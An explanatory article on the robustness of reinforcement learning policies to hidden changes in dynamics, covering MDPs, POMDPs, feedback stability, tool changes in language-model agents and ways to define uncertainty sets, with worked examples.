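# Robustness of reinforcement learning policies to hidden changes in their environment

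## What a policy takes for granted about its environment

Reinforcement learning methods find a policy by trying actions and favouring those that earn reward. A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to the action it takes. It suits the conditions it was trained in and may work less well in others. For example, *SHOES* (Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that learned to walk barefoot in simulation and moves more slowly than commanded when it wears shoes.

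Shoes change the shape, mass and grip of the feet, and a policy may not sense any of these directly. A heavier load or a wet floor can have a similar effect. Control engineers, who call the policy a controller and the environment the plant, have worked on such hidden changes for decades. Reinforcement learning researchers took up the problem later, often using similar ideas under other names. Both groups begin with a mathematical description of the environment, so it helps to know what that description usually includes and omits.

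### The Markov decision process

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, defines the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything outside it. By this definition, a robot's own motors and feet belong to the environment, because the policy can send them commands but cannot determine how they respond.

At each step the environment is in some state, which describes the situation at that moment. For a cart that carries an upright pole, the state would be the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. The agent picks an action, such as a push to the left. The dynamics, written P(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each possible next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. Each step also comes with a reward, which is a single number, such as 1 for every step on which the pole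 is still up. The states, actions, dynamics, rewards and a distribution over starting states together make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

The usual way to combine rewards from different times is the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so the quicker route has a slightly higher return. Murphy also interprets γ as an assumption about lifespan, in which the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. For a robot that acts ten times a second, γ = 0.95 then corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds.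 The designer wants the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over the randomness in the dynamics.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, has a three-state example small enough to work by hand. Read it as a courier's round. From the depot the courier takes either the north road or the south road. The north road leads to the customer with probability p and to a roadblock with probability 1 − p, and for the south road the odds run the other way. From either place the courier returns to the depot, with a payment of 1 after reaching the customer and nothing after a roadblock. Suppose p = 0.1. The best policy is to go south every time, and with γ = 0.9 its expected return from the depot is about 4.3. (A road that never failed would earn 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.74, and the south road earns nine tenths of that.)

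If p changes to 0.9 but the policy does not, the depot looks the same as before, the courier still goes south, and the expected return is about 0.5.

### Assumptions inside the definition

Murphy treats an MDP as the special case in which the agent's observation completely reveals the environment's state. If the state contains everything relevant, memory is useless. Grand-Clément defines a policy as a function of the whole history of states and actions, but when an MDP has finitely many states and actions and the return is discounted, some policy that depends only on the current state does as well as any other. Such policies are easy to store and run, but they keep no record of the past, so a courier who follows one cannot notice that the south road has begun to fail.

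The dynamics P also have no time index. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines an MDP as stationary if the joint distribution of next state and reward stays the same over time, and as non-stationary otherwise. Ren, Sootla and colleagues (2022) write in *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* that most of the well-known successes of reinforcement learning rely on stationary MDPs. Their example of non-stationarity is a self-driving car in changing weather, which affects visibility and tyre grip. An MDP can describe driving in any one road condition, but an MDP for a dry road is no longer accurate once it rains.

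P comes from the nominal model, which is the single description of the dynamics, either a set of equations or a simulator, for which the policy was designed or trained. A policy that is optimal for the nominal model can still perform poorly on the real machine. LibreTexts' *Robust stability in SISO systems* (SISO means one input and one output) warns that mathematical models of a plant are almost never perfect. A dynamics shift is any difference between the dynamics in training and those in use.

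Reinforcement learning does not require knowing the dynamics beforehand. When the model is known and there are few states and actions, dynamic programming can compute the best policy directly. Reinforcement learning is for the more common case in which nobody has the model. A courier who does not know p can try both roads a few dozen times, count the successes and settle on the better road. This works because the environment is fixed, so every trip is evidence about every later trip.

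The courier's counts can also mislead if they were made in a different town, or in the right town before the repair crew moved to the other road. In the first case the evidence was wrong from the start, while in the second it was right but went out of date. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) discusses the second case for agents that adapt by consulting a stored history of their interactions. In a fixed task, more history usually provides more evidence. Once conditions can change, old experience may be useful, obsolete or misleading, and it may become useful again if the old conditions return, so discarding everything old is not a complete answer.

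### When the hidden quantity changes

A latent parameter is a quantity that affects the dynamics but that the agent does not observe. The courier's p is one, and friction and payload are the usual examples in robotics. An agent's options for handling a latent parameter depend heavily on when the parameter changes, which the literature tends to measure in episodes. An episode is one complete run from a starting state to an end, such as a single flight.

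The easiest case is a parameter that is unknown but constant. For example, a robot arm's gearbox might be slightly stiffer than the drawings specify and stay that way. What the agent learns about the stiffness remains true, so the agent gives up return only while it is learning.

In other problems, the parameter changes between episodes but stays fixed during each one. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) gives the example of an agent that swings bats of different weights and lengths. A bat's length does not change during a swing, and the agent knows when it has picked up a new bat. Other examples in the paper are a cup holding an unknown amount of liquid and an unfamiliar car. The model draws a parameter θ from a fixed distribution at the start of each task instance and holds it constant until the next, so the dynamics become T(s′ | s, a, θ). Successive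 values of θ are independent, so the last bat is no better a guide to the next than any earlier one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (2020) instead lets an episode's parameters depend on those of earlier episodes, so past episodes help to predict the next one. For example, a cutting tool gets slightly duller with each job.

Changes are hardest to handle when they happen within an episode and without any signal. *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* (2022) models the hidden condition as constant for stretches of irregular length, with abrupt, unsignalled switches between them. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) considers gradual drift, for example along a noisy sine wave, so that earlier values recur. Ren and colleagues add the failure of an actuator, a motor or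 other part that turns commands into motion. In a "soft" failure the action loses some percentage of its effect, and in a "hard" failure it has no effect. A soft failure in one actuator can overload the others and start a chain of failures. The agent has to detect the change and adjust to it while still acting, and what it learned recently may now make it perform worse.

The boundaries between these cases depend partly on the length of time considered. For example, a payload that stays fixed during each flight but changes between flights is constant only in a study of a single flight.

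### Hidden conditions as hidden state

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP whose state the agent cannot see directly. The agent instead receives an observation, which may be noisy or incomplete, drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the state. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze could see the same view of a door from many places, each of which may require a different action.

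A latent parameter fits easily into this scheme. Ren and colleagues write the full state as a pair (s, z), where s is the part the agent observes and z is the hidden condition. The pair has the Markov property even though s alone does not. Formally, the dynamics are also fixed again, because the same law can govern the pair while z changes from dry weather to wet. But someone has to specify that law, including the values z can take and how often it switches, and any mistake there is a modelling error.

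In a POMDP the best action depends on the belief state, the probability of each possible hidden state given everything observed so far, so a record of past observations can help the agent choose. The agent updates the belief state at every step using Bayes' rule. Suppose the courier knows that p is either 0.1 or 0.9 and considers them equally likely. A trip south is nine times as likely to end at a roadblock if p = 0.9 as if p = 0.1, so one such trip raises the probability that p = 0.9 from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second raises it to about 0.99.

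The same arithmetic shows the effect of wrongly assuming that p is constant. If the courier makes this assumption and the first ten trips south all reach the customer, the odds in favour of p = 0.1 are 9¹⁰ to 1. If p then changes to 0.9, the courier needs ten more failures than successes on the south road before the odds are even again. A courier who allowed for a change on any given day would switch roads much sooner. *DynaMITE-RL* (2024) points out this limitation in the Bayes-adaptive framework, a standard way of acting on such beliefs, which assumes the hidden condition is static throughout an episode.

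Computing exact beliefs is practical only in small problems, and Murphy calls the general computation "wildly intractable". Doshi-Velez and Konidaris explain that hidden parameters of the bat-and-cup kind are easier to handle, because each instance is an ordinary MDP once θ is known, and θ stays fixed while the agent estimates it.

### Feedback and stability

An action changes the state, and the new state determines the next action. Control engineers call this feedback, which a Caltech textbook page defines as the interaction of systems connected so that each influences the other. The loop is closed when the connection runs in a cycle, and open when the cycle is broken, for instance when a controller plays back a fixed list of commands whatever the sensors read. Feedback lets a policy correct errors that nobody predicted, but it may also cause instability, and it feeds measurement noise into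 the system, according to lecture slides from Lund University.

The instability can appear in a system with only one variable, such as the temperature of a tank of water with a device that can heat or cool it. Let x be the error in degrees above the target temperature, u the device's setting, and b the number of degrees the water temperature changes in one time step per unit of u. The next error is then x + bu. The controller applies a correction proportional to the error, u = −kx, so each step multiplies the error by 1 − bk. The error shrinks toward zero if this factor is between −1 and 1, and grows without limit if it is below −1 or above 1.

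The latent parameter here is the amount of water, because the same heat warms half as much water by twice as many degrees. The designer assumes a full tank, with b = 1, and picks k = 0.8. The table shows how an initial error of 10 degrees changes over two steps, both for this k and for a smaller k.

| Water in the tank | b | Error with k = 0.8 | Error with k = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 1 | 10, 2, 0.4 | 10, 7, 4.9 |
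| Half full | 2 | 10, −6, 3.6 | 10, 4, 1.6 |
| One third full | 3 | 10, −14, 19.6 | 10, 1, 0.1 |

With k = 0.8 and a half-full tank, the water overshoots at each step but eventually settles. When the tank is one-third full, the overshoot grows with each step. Each correction is still in the right direction but is too large for the amount of water left.

Stability also covers ongoing disturbances from outside. The University of Notre Dame's *Stability, Robustness and Performance* defines it as bounded inputs producing bounded outputs. If draughts push the temperature by up to 1 degree per step, the full tank with k = 0.8 ends up within 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 degrees of its target and the half-full tank within 2.5, but the error has no bound when the tank is one-third full. A hidden change in the dynamics can cause a steady loss, like the money the courier loses on the wrong road, or it can make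 a loop unstable, so that each error produces a larger one.

A robust policy is a single rule, fixed during use, meant to perform acceptably under all the dynamics the designer regards as possible. For example, k = 0.3 performs acceptably at all three water levels, although it responds slowly when the tank is full. An adaptive policy changes its behaviour as it learns about the dynamics during use. It could estimate b from how far the temperature moved after the last correction, and set k to match.

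## Why deployed environments are neither fixed nor fully observed

### Sources of change

Many things besides the amount of water in a tank can differ between training and use. Some differ from the first day, because no physical measurement is exact. If the tank's gauge is accurate to 10 per cent, a tank that reads full holds between 90 and 110 per cent of the stated amount, and b lies between about 0.91 and 1.11.

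Other differences develop later. If a delivery robot measures distance by counting wheel turns, and wear takes 2 per cent off the diameter of its wheels, the robot stops a metre short on a 50-metre trip. A cart with twice the mass gains half as much speed from the same push. If rain halves the friction between tyres and road, a car's braking distance doubles. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) lists weather, wear, low traction and dropped camera frames among the conditions that deployed agents will meet, but does not measure how common they are.

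Delays also vary, because a controller that gets its readings over a shared network acts on slightly old information whose age depends on the traffic. Suppose the water in the full tank, with b = 1 and k = 0.8, has been 10 degrees too warm for some time when the controller switches on. With fresh readings, the error would shrink at every step. If every reading is two steps old, the same policy on the same tank keeps correcting an error that has already gone. The water swings to 15.6 degrees below the target, then to 21.5 above it, and the swings keep growing. With k = 0.3, the same delay causes some overshoot, but the error still dies away.

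Software changes when providers withdraw APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another, or revise the request formats they accept (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

People may also change their behaviour in response to the policy. Pedestrians who learn that a cautious self-driving car always stops may start stepping out in front of it, so the car meets more of them than it did in testing. An adversary picks whichever change does the most harm. Suppose a thief knows the courier's habits and can set p anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 before each trip. If the courier always goes south, the thief sets p = 0.9 and the expected return is again about 0.5. If the courier instead tosses a coin at the depot, they reach the customer half the time whatever p the thief sets, and the expected return is about 2.4.

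### Dynamics, observations and wording

A change in dynamics alters what an action does, whereas a change in observation alters only what the agent sees. For example, if the tank's thermometer starts to read a degree too high, the water still heats and cools normally, but the controller settles one degree below the target. This failure is much milder than the growing swings of the nearly empty tank, although an observation error can be just as dangerous in a system with less margin for error.

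Agents that act by writing text can also face a change in wording, in which a command has a new name but does the same thing. Whether this changes the dynamics depends on what counts as an action. If the action is the literal text that the agent sends, the dynamics change, because the old text now produces an error. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) takes this view. But the agent can normally read the new name in its instructions, whereas a change such as a wet floor usually comes without notice.

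### Uncertainty left over from training

A policy can face a hidden condition even if nothing changes after training and every state is visible. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this follows from training on a limited number of situations. Many environments would fit everything the agent saw in training but differ in new situations, and the agent cannot tell which of them it is in.

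Ghosh and colleagues formalise this by starting with a prior, P(M), which gives the probability of each possible environment M before training. The training data D update it to a posterior, P(M | D). They then define a POMDP in which each episode draws one M from the posterior and keeps it until the episode ends. The full state is the pair (M, s), but the agent sees only s. They call this the epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. If the prior is correct, a policy's expected return in the real environment, given the training data, equals its expected return in the epistemic POMDP. The best policy for new situations is therefore the best policy for a partially observed problem, and such policies generally need memory. In practice nobody knows the correct prior, so the result describes good behaviour but doesn't provide a method for achieving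 it.

The paper's main example is a guessing game. The agent sees a small picture of a piece of clothing and has to say which of ten categories it belongs to. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the agent guesses again at the same picture, for up to 20 steps. The picture fully determines the answer, so this is an ordinary MDP, and the best policy names the right category on the first guess.

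Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent to label 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, and tested it on new pictures. When it guessed wrong, it repeated the same guess at every later step. A policy that depends only on the current state should be expected to do this, because the state is still the same picture after a wrong guess. They compared the agent with two others, one that guesses at random after its first mistake and one that tries labels in order of confidence without repeating any. All three performed equally well on the training pictures, but DQN did worst on the new ones.

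We can calculate the size of the difference in an invented case. Suppose the first guess is right for nine out of ten new pictures.

| After a wrong first guess, the agent | Average return over all pictures |
| --- | --- |
| Repeats the guess | −2.0 |
| Guesses at random among all ten labels | −0.9 |
| Tries the other nine labels in random order | −0.5 |
| Tries the other nine, and the next is always right | −0.1 |

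An agent that tries the remaining labels in order of confidence should fall between the last two rows. It is no better at recognizing clothing than the agent that repeats its first guess, but it uses the penalty as evidence that the guess may be wrong.

An agent without memory can do better by guessing at random than by always picking the likeliest label. Let p(y) be the probability that label y is correct, given the picture and the training data, and let π(y) be the probability that the agent picks it at each step. If y is correct and there is no step limit, the agent makes 1/π(y) − 1 wrong guesses on average. The average over labels, weighted by p(y), is smallest when π(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y). For two labels with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, this means picking them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, which gives 0.8 wrong guesses on average. Picking them with probabilities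 0.8 and 0.2 gives 1.0, and an agent with memory can average 0.2. An agent that always picks the likelier label will never guess correctly in one episode out of five.

The hidden uncertainty does no harm if a single policy is best in every environment that fits the training data, but it can do harm if that policy is best in only nearly all of them. In an example adapted from a proof by Ghosh and colleagues, there are two possible environments. Pressing a button earns 1 per step in the first, which has probability 0.99, and loses 200 per step in the second, which has probability 0.01. Always pressing the button is the best policy with 99 per cent probability, but it loses about 1 per step on average. Never pressing it loses nothing, and pressing it at random half the time loses half as much as always pressing it.

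They also tested a practical remedy, LEEP, on four video games from the Procgen benchmark, which generates new levels automatically. The agent trained on 200 levels of each game. LEEP trains four policies on different random samples of those levels, penalises each for departing from a combined policy, and uses the combined policy on new levels. It earned more than PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on three games and about the same on the fourth. They picked games with a known large gap between training and test performance, so LEEP had more room to help than it would elsewhere. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO's return on new levels fell during training and finished below that of the random policy it started from.

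### Language-model agents with changed tools

These effects are easy to test with language-model agents, because a researcher can change one part of a software environment without changing the rest. Kim and colleagues changed only the interface. They trained small open models (Qwen2.5 with 3 or 7 billion parameters) on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cleaning a knife and putting it in a drawer. The agents had 13 tools in training. The harder test provided the same operations through five tools with new names, so that `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. The houses and tasks followed the same rules, and the instructions described the new tools.

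The study also varied the harness, the code that determines the model's input. The minimal harness gave a one-line description of each tool. A middle version also listed the tools usable at each step. The richest version added fuller descriptions of the tools and a reminder of what the agent was carrying.

The 7-billion-parameter model, trained with the minimal harness and the common algorithm GRPO, completed 2.7 per cent of tasks with the regrouped tools. The same model without that training completed 13.5 per cent, so training on one interface had made it worse at using another. With GiGPO, an algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps, success fell by 47.8 points with the minimal harness, 45.2 with the middle one and 17.3 (from 86.9 to 69.6 per cent) with the richest. Most of the failures were malformed calls, which made up 81 per cent of attempts with the minimal harness. The agent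 often called tools such as `GoTo`, which existed in neither version.

Simply renaming the 13 tools did much less damage. The harder test gave a similar pattern on a shopping benchmark, where success under the minimal harness fell from 54.7 to 33.5 per cent. The richest harness adds two kinds of information at once, so the comparison can't show which one helped. The list of usable tools also comes from the simulator, which holds the true state of the house, and a real deployment may have no such source.

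Lv and colleagues tested a wider range of changes in a setting called OpenAgent. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to answer 6,050 questions about places in Beijing by calling 12 tools, which looked up details such as coordinates, phone numbers and prices. They scrambled the names and numbers so that the model could not answer from memory. They trained one version by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce correct demonstrations, and another by reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of 880 test questions each version answered correctly after training. Where it gives a range, the range spans the results for three tools, changed one at a time.

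| Change at test time | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82 | 91 |
| New keyword in the format for calls | 82 | 92 |
| Question padded with irrelevant text | 75 | 61 |
| Tool name replaced by a random code | 60–68 | 79–91 |
| New discount in a price tool, stated in its description | 69 | 92 |
| Familiar tool no longer does its old job | 41–57 | 64–74 |
| Tool returns an error | 46–61 | 54–76 |
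| Tool returns an error that names a replacement | 49–65 | 89–90 |
| Tools depend on one another in a new order | 40 | 44 |

The second, third and fourth rows are changes in wording, and the rest change what the tools do or how they fit together. Reinforcement learning was more robust to most changes of both kinds, but it lost 30 points when the question contained irrelevant text, while fine-tuning lost 7. Neither method was robust to the new order of dependencies, although the tool descriptions included it.

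Lv and colleagues trace the weakness of the fine-tuned model to its demonstrations, in which every call succeeds, so the model never had a reason to react to a failed one. They score how quickly an agent gives up on a broken tool, with 1 for switching after a single failed call and values near 0 for repeated attempts. Fine-tuning removed an ability the model already had. When the distance tool failed and named its replacement, the model scored 0.99 before any training, 0.12 after fine-tuning and 0.99 after reinforcement learning.

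Both versions also tended to answer questions that had become impossible. When a necessary tool failed and had no substitute, the fine-tuned model declined to answer in 0.2 per cent of cases, compared with 12.2 per cent for the untrained model. The reinforcement-learning version often acknowledged the failure and then made up an answer. Its training rewarded correct answers and formatting, and every training question had an answer, so it had never earned a reward by declining.

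Their remedy, perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, replaces 30 per cent of the clean demonstrations with altered ones. Some contain an unexpected error followed by a recovery, some contain a fatal error followed by a refusal, and some use reworded tool names and descriptions. In the test where a familiar tool's function had changed, accuracy had been 50 per cent below the undisturbed level, and fine-tuning reduced that loss to 4 per cent. Refusals after a fatal error rose from 0.2 to 99.6 per cent, while accuracy on solvable questions stayed within about 10 per cent of the undisturbed level, so the model wasn't refusing everything.

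The paper also reports that the loss under the new order of dependencies fell from 28 per cent to 9.8 per cent. The size of that gain is uncertain, because the appendix gives 52 per cent as the original loss for the new order and 28 per cent as the loss for moving the task to a medical setting. In a further test, with only the fatal-error examples, the model refused 99.2 per cent of impossible questions but still lost 39 per cent of its accuracy when the familiar tool changed. Training on altered demonstrations seems to prepare a model for the kinds of change they contain, but there is less reason to expect it to help with others.

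Both training studies used small models. Lv and colleagues repeated part of their study with a real driving-distance service instead of the simulated tool and found the same patterns.

### Language-model agents with changed rules

In many of these tests, the agent could read about the change in a tool description or an error message. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka built a puzzle in which the agent has to work out what changed. It moves around a grid to collect three keys and leave through a door, and it sees only the five-by-five area around itself. Some tiles follow an undisclosed rule. If the agent has plenty of energy, activating one of these tiles produces a key half the time. If its energy is low and a hazard is next to the tile, the tile turns into a hazard. Otherwise, the tile becomes an empty square.

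The dynamics also change during the game. Every 25 steps, a hidden "weather" setting can alter how reliably moves work and how quickly energy drains. Every 50 steps, the game suddenly moves the player elsewhere on the grid, and every 100 steps the player's moves may become less reliable. Hazards also spread. Observation changes too, since the player may misread up to a fifth of the squares in view. The instructions include a warning that the environment can shift, and a log lists some shifts as they happen but does not give the new rules.

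Five language models each played 50 games on each grid size. The best success rate was 50 per cent on the six-by-six grid, 42 per cent on the eight-by-eight and 38 per cent on the ten-by-ten. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 48 per cent on the smallest grid to 26 per cent on the largest, and Qwen3 won one of its 150 games.

The puzzle is clearly hard for these models, but the results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the changes, because the main experiment didn't include the same games without them. On the smallest grid, the four stronger models each averaged between 23 and 43 steps per win, so many of their wins probably came before the first jump and well before the player's own abilities changed. With 50 games, a success rate near 40 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points, which is larger than many of the gaps between models.

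Some disturbances appeared to help when they were tested one at a time. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it jumped to a new place every ten steps, perhaps because the jumps helped it explore. But each setting had only five games, so a single game changed the success rate by 20 percentage points.

### Where the assumption holds well enough

Some environments, such as chess, are fixed and visible enough for ordinary methods. The rules stay the same from game to game, so a program can practise under the rules that will apply later, and both players can see the position and the record of moves. The opponent's habits are hidden, but a strategy that is optimal against the best possible play does at least as well against anyone weaker.

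Physical systems can also be nearly fixed and fully observed if engineers have measured them carefully and their conditions stay within a narrow range. With the 10 per cent gauge error and k = 0.8, each step reduces the tank's temperature error to between 11 and 27 per cent of its previous size, compared with the 20 per cent the designer expected. For some standard designs, a controller computed from an almost correct model performs almost as well as one computed from the true model.

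When an environment is fixed and fully observed, the policy needs no memory, old data remain valid, and a test passed last year is still some evidence of performance today. The designer can also choose a faster policy, such as k = 0.8 for a tank that always stays full.

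## Stating what may change and choosing what to optimise

Before picking an algorithm for an environment that will change, a designer has to choose the uncertainty set, which is the collection of dynamics to regard as possible. The designer also has to decide how to score a policy that does well under some of those dynamics and badly under others.

### Ways to write the uncertainty down

The simplest way to describe what may change is to list ranges. A designer might allow a payload of 0 to 5 kg, or set lower and upper bounds on each transition probability, as in a 1973 model that Ou and Bi (2024) describe in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*. Ranges for physical quantities can come from data sheets, measurements and the limits of intended use. Ou and Bi point out that sensible ranges for probabilities are harder to find.

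A list of parameter ranges doesn't show which values are likely or which occur together. Suppose three independent parameters each have a 5 per cent chance of being near the bad end of their range. All three will be near the bad end together in about one case in 8,000, but a policy designed for the worst case must still handle that combination. Ranges also miss any effect that has no parameter, such as the sloshing of a payload when only its weight is given a range.

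Another option is to estimate the probability of each next state from data and then admit every distribution within some distance of the estimate. This gives a ball of transition probabilities, and its contents depend on how the designer measures distance:

- The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities, and total variation is half of that. If the estimate for three outcomes is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), then (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is at an L1 distance of 0.2 and a total variation of 0.1.
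- The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/p̂), depends on the ratio of each probability p to its estimate p̂. It is infinite if p allows an outcome that the estimate rules out. If a robot never slipped in 100 recorded crossings, no KL ball around those counts contains dynamics in which it slips, however large the radius. A total variation ball does contain some.
- The Wasserstein distance also counts how far the probability has to move. Suppose the estimate is that a robot always stops after 1 metre. A 10 per cent chance of stopping at 2 metres instead is a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 from this, and a 10 per cent chance of stopping at 11 metres is a distance of 1. Total variation is 0.1 in both cases.

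All of these need a radius and recorded transitions from every state and action that matters. For the Wasserstein distance, the designer must also define the distance between any two states. Deriving the Wasserstein radius from samples may require another assumption. *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (2026) requires the unknown distribution to be light-tailed, so that extreme values are very rare. A smaller radius means that the designer trusts the data more. In the setting of *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018), a Wasserstein radius of 0 treats the sample as the true distribution, and a radius of 2 or more gives the classical worst-case problem, which ignores how likely the possibilities are.

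Control engineers often represent the real machine as the nominal model plus a bounded error block, which receives the same input and adds an unknown output. They assume only that this added output is at most a stated fraction of the nominal one. For the water tank with b = 1, a 10 per cent block covers every b from 0.9 to 1.1. It also covers small errors that no value of b describes, such as a heater that responds slightly unevenly.

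The bound can vary with frequency. A short delay hardly alters an input that rises and falls slowly, but it can invert a fast one, an error of 200 per cent. Engineers set the bound by driving the machine with inputs at many frequencies and measuring the largest gap between its output and the model's. An error block assigns no probabilities to the errors it covers, and it may include errors the machine could never produce. It gives no protection against errors larger than the bound, such as the 100 per cent error of a half-full tank.

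A prior distribution over the latent parameters also specifies how likely each value is. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) use one in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, a simulation study of prostate cancer. In their model, cells that respond to the drug abiraterone compete with cells that resist it. The latent parameters, which differ between simulated patients, are the starting number of each kind of cell, the strength of the competition and the growth rate. Every 28 days, the policy uses past treatments and blood marker readings to decide whether to give the drug.

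A prior needs data from many instances, which here means many patients rather than many readings from one. The model's parameters were fitted to 32 patients, with the same competition strength and growth factor for all of them. The fit was poorer for three patients, so Xie and colleagues treat both values as uncertain. They also prove a limit on how much a policy can lose by training on N sampled patients instead of the whole population. With four hidden parameters, the limit shrinks roughly as N to the power −1/4, so halving it takes about 16 times as many patients.

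A simulator can produce that many, which helps if the simulated population is broad enough to include the real patients. In the study, policies trained on a broad invented population did about as well on the 32 fitted patients as policies trained on a population matched to those patients. But if the prior gives a value zero probability, no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the likelihood.

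### A radius from 100 samples

For the L1 distance, an inequality that Weissman and others published in 2003 turns a number of samples into a radius. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018) restate it in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*. Let p be the true distribution over k possible next states and p̂ the observed frequencies in n independent samples. Then

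P(‖p̂ − p‖₁ ≥ ε) ≤ (2ᵏ − 2) exp(−nε²/2).

(The original has an extra factor that depends on p and can make the bound tighter. Leaving it out gives a version that holds for every p.) For 95 per cent confidence, the designer sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for the radius:

ε = √(2 ln((2ᵏ − 2)/0.05) / n).

With 3 next states and 100 samples, (2³ − 2)/0.05 is 120, whose natural logarithm is 4.79, so ε = √(9.57/100), or about 0.31.

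Suppose those 100 samples come from a robot that tries to stop at a mark. It stopped on the mark 70 times, stopped short 20 times and hit the wall 10 times. An L1 radius of 0.31 lets up to half that much probability move from one outcome to another, so the set includes dynamics in which the robot hits the wall 25 per cent of the time. The table shows how this changes with more data if the frequencies stay the same.

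| Samples | L1 radius | Highest probability of hitting the wall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.31 | 25% |
| 400 | 0.15 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 12% |

The radius shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as much data. It also grows with the number of possible next states. With 100 possible next states, 100 samples give a radius of 1.2, which is loose because two distributions can be at most 2 apart. Reducing the radius to 0.31 takes about 1,500 samples. Petrik and Russell (2019) note in *Beyond Confidence Regions* that the whole dataset must grow roughly with the square of the number of states, since there are more states to sample from and each needs more samples.

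The 95 per cent also applies to only one action in one state. To cover six state-action pairs, the designer can divide the 5 per cent chance of error among them, which raises the radius from 0.31 to 0.36. Most worst-case methods then assume that each state's probabilities can vary independently of the others, which is called rectangularity. They do this because the usual step-by-step calculation does not work in general without it, as *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proves.

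The inequality is cautious because it holds for any distribution. A designer with a prior can often justify a smaller ball, provided the prior is reasonable. Petrik and Russell give an example with ten recorded transitions, split 3, 2 and 5 among three next states, and a prior that treats all distributions over those states as equally likely. At 90 per cent confidence, the Weissman radius for these data is 0.9, while a ball around the posterior mean needs a radius of about 0.5.

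### What more data cannot cover

All of these radii measure sampling error, the difference between the observed frequencies and the probabilities that produced them. Petrik and Russell's one stated assumption about the data is that each recorded next state came from the true transition probabilities. Like the courier's counts, old records can mislead if the probabilities have since changed. They can also mislead if the probabilities depend on something the model omits. A larger sample from the same source will not help in either case.

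Suppose a robot crosses a floor that is dry on nine days out of ten and wet on the others. At full speed it always succeeds when the floor is dry and always falls when it is wet. The designer's model omits the wetness of the floor and treats falls as independent accidents. From 10,000 fast crossings on as many different days, the designer estimates that 10 per cent end in a fall. With two possible outcomes, the uncertainty set around this estimate has an L1 radius of 0.03. The true dynamics are at a distance of 0.2 from the estimate on a dry day and 1.8 on a wet one, so the set contains neither. Just after a fall, another fast crossing on the same day is certain to fail, but under the model it still has a 90 per cent chance of success.

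This is a case of unmodelled dynamics, meaning real behaviour that no model in the designer's family can reproduce. Another 10,000 crossings would only shrink the ball further around a kind of floor that doesn't exist, so recording the floor's condition would help more. Similarly, the simulated patients all follow one pair of equations, for sensitive and resistant cells, so a million of them would not include a tumour with a third kind of cell. A designer can enlarge the set as a precaution, but deciding how much to add takes engineering judgement, which the inequality cannot replace.

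### One floor, several criteria

Now suppose the designer knows that floors can be wet, but the robot cannot see whether today's floor is wet. A fast crossing earns a reward of 10 if the floor is dry and −20 if it is wet. A slow crossing earns 4 either way. The robot can also probe the floor first, which reduces its reward by 1 but shows for certain whether the floor is wet. If it then chooses the better speed, it earns 9 on a dry floor and 3 on a wet one.

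| Policy | Dry (probability 0.9) | Wet (probability 0.1) | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 10 | −20 | 7 | −20 | 24 |
| Slow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Probe, then choose | 9 | 3 | 8.4 | 3 | 1 |

A designer who is sure that the floor is dry picks the fast crossing and expects to earn 10. The real average is 7.

Probing has the highest average, 8.4. Calculating the average requires a probability for each floor, but a rough one is enough here because probing has the highest average whenever the chance of a wet floor is between about 4 and 83 per cent. Maximising the average makes sense for a robot that will make thousands of crossings and can tolerate an occasional fall. It is harder to defend if the probability is a guess or one fall would be a disaster.

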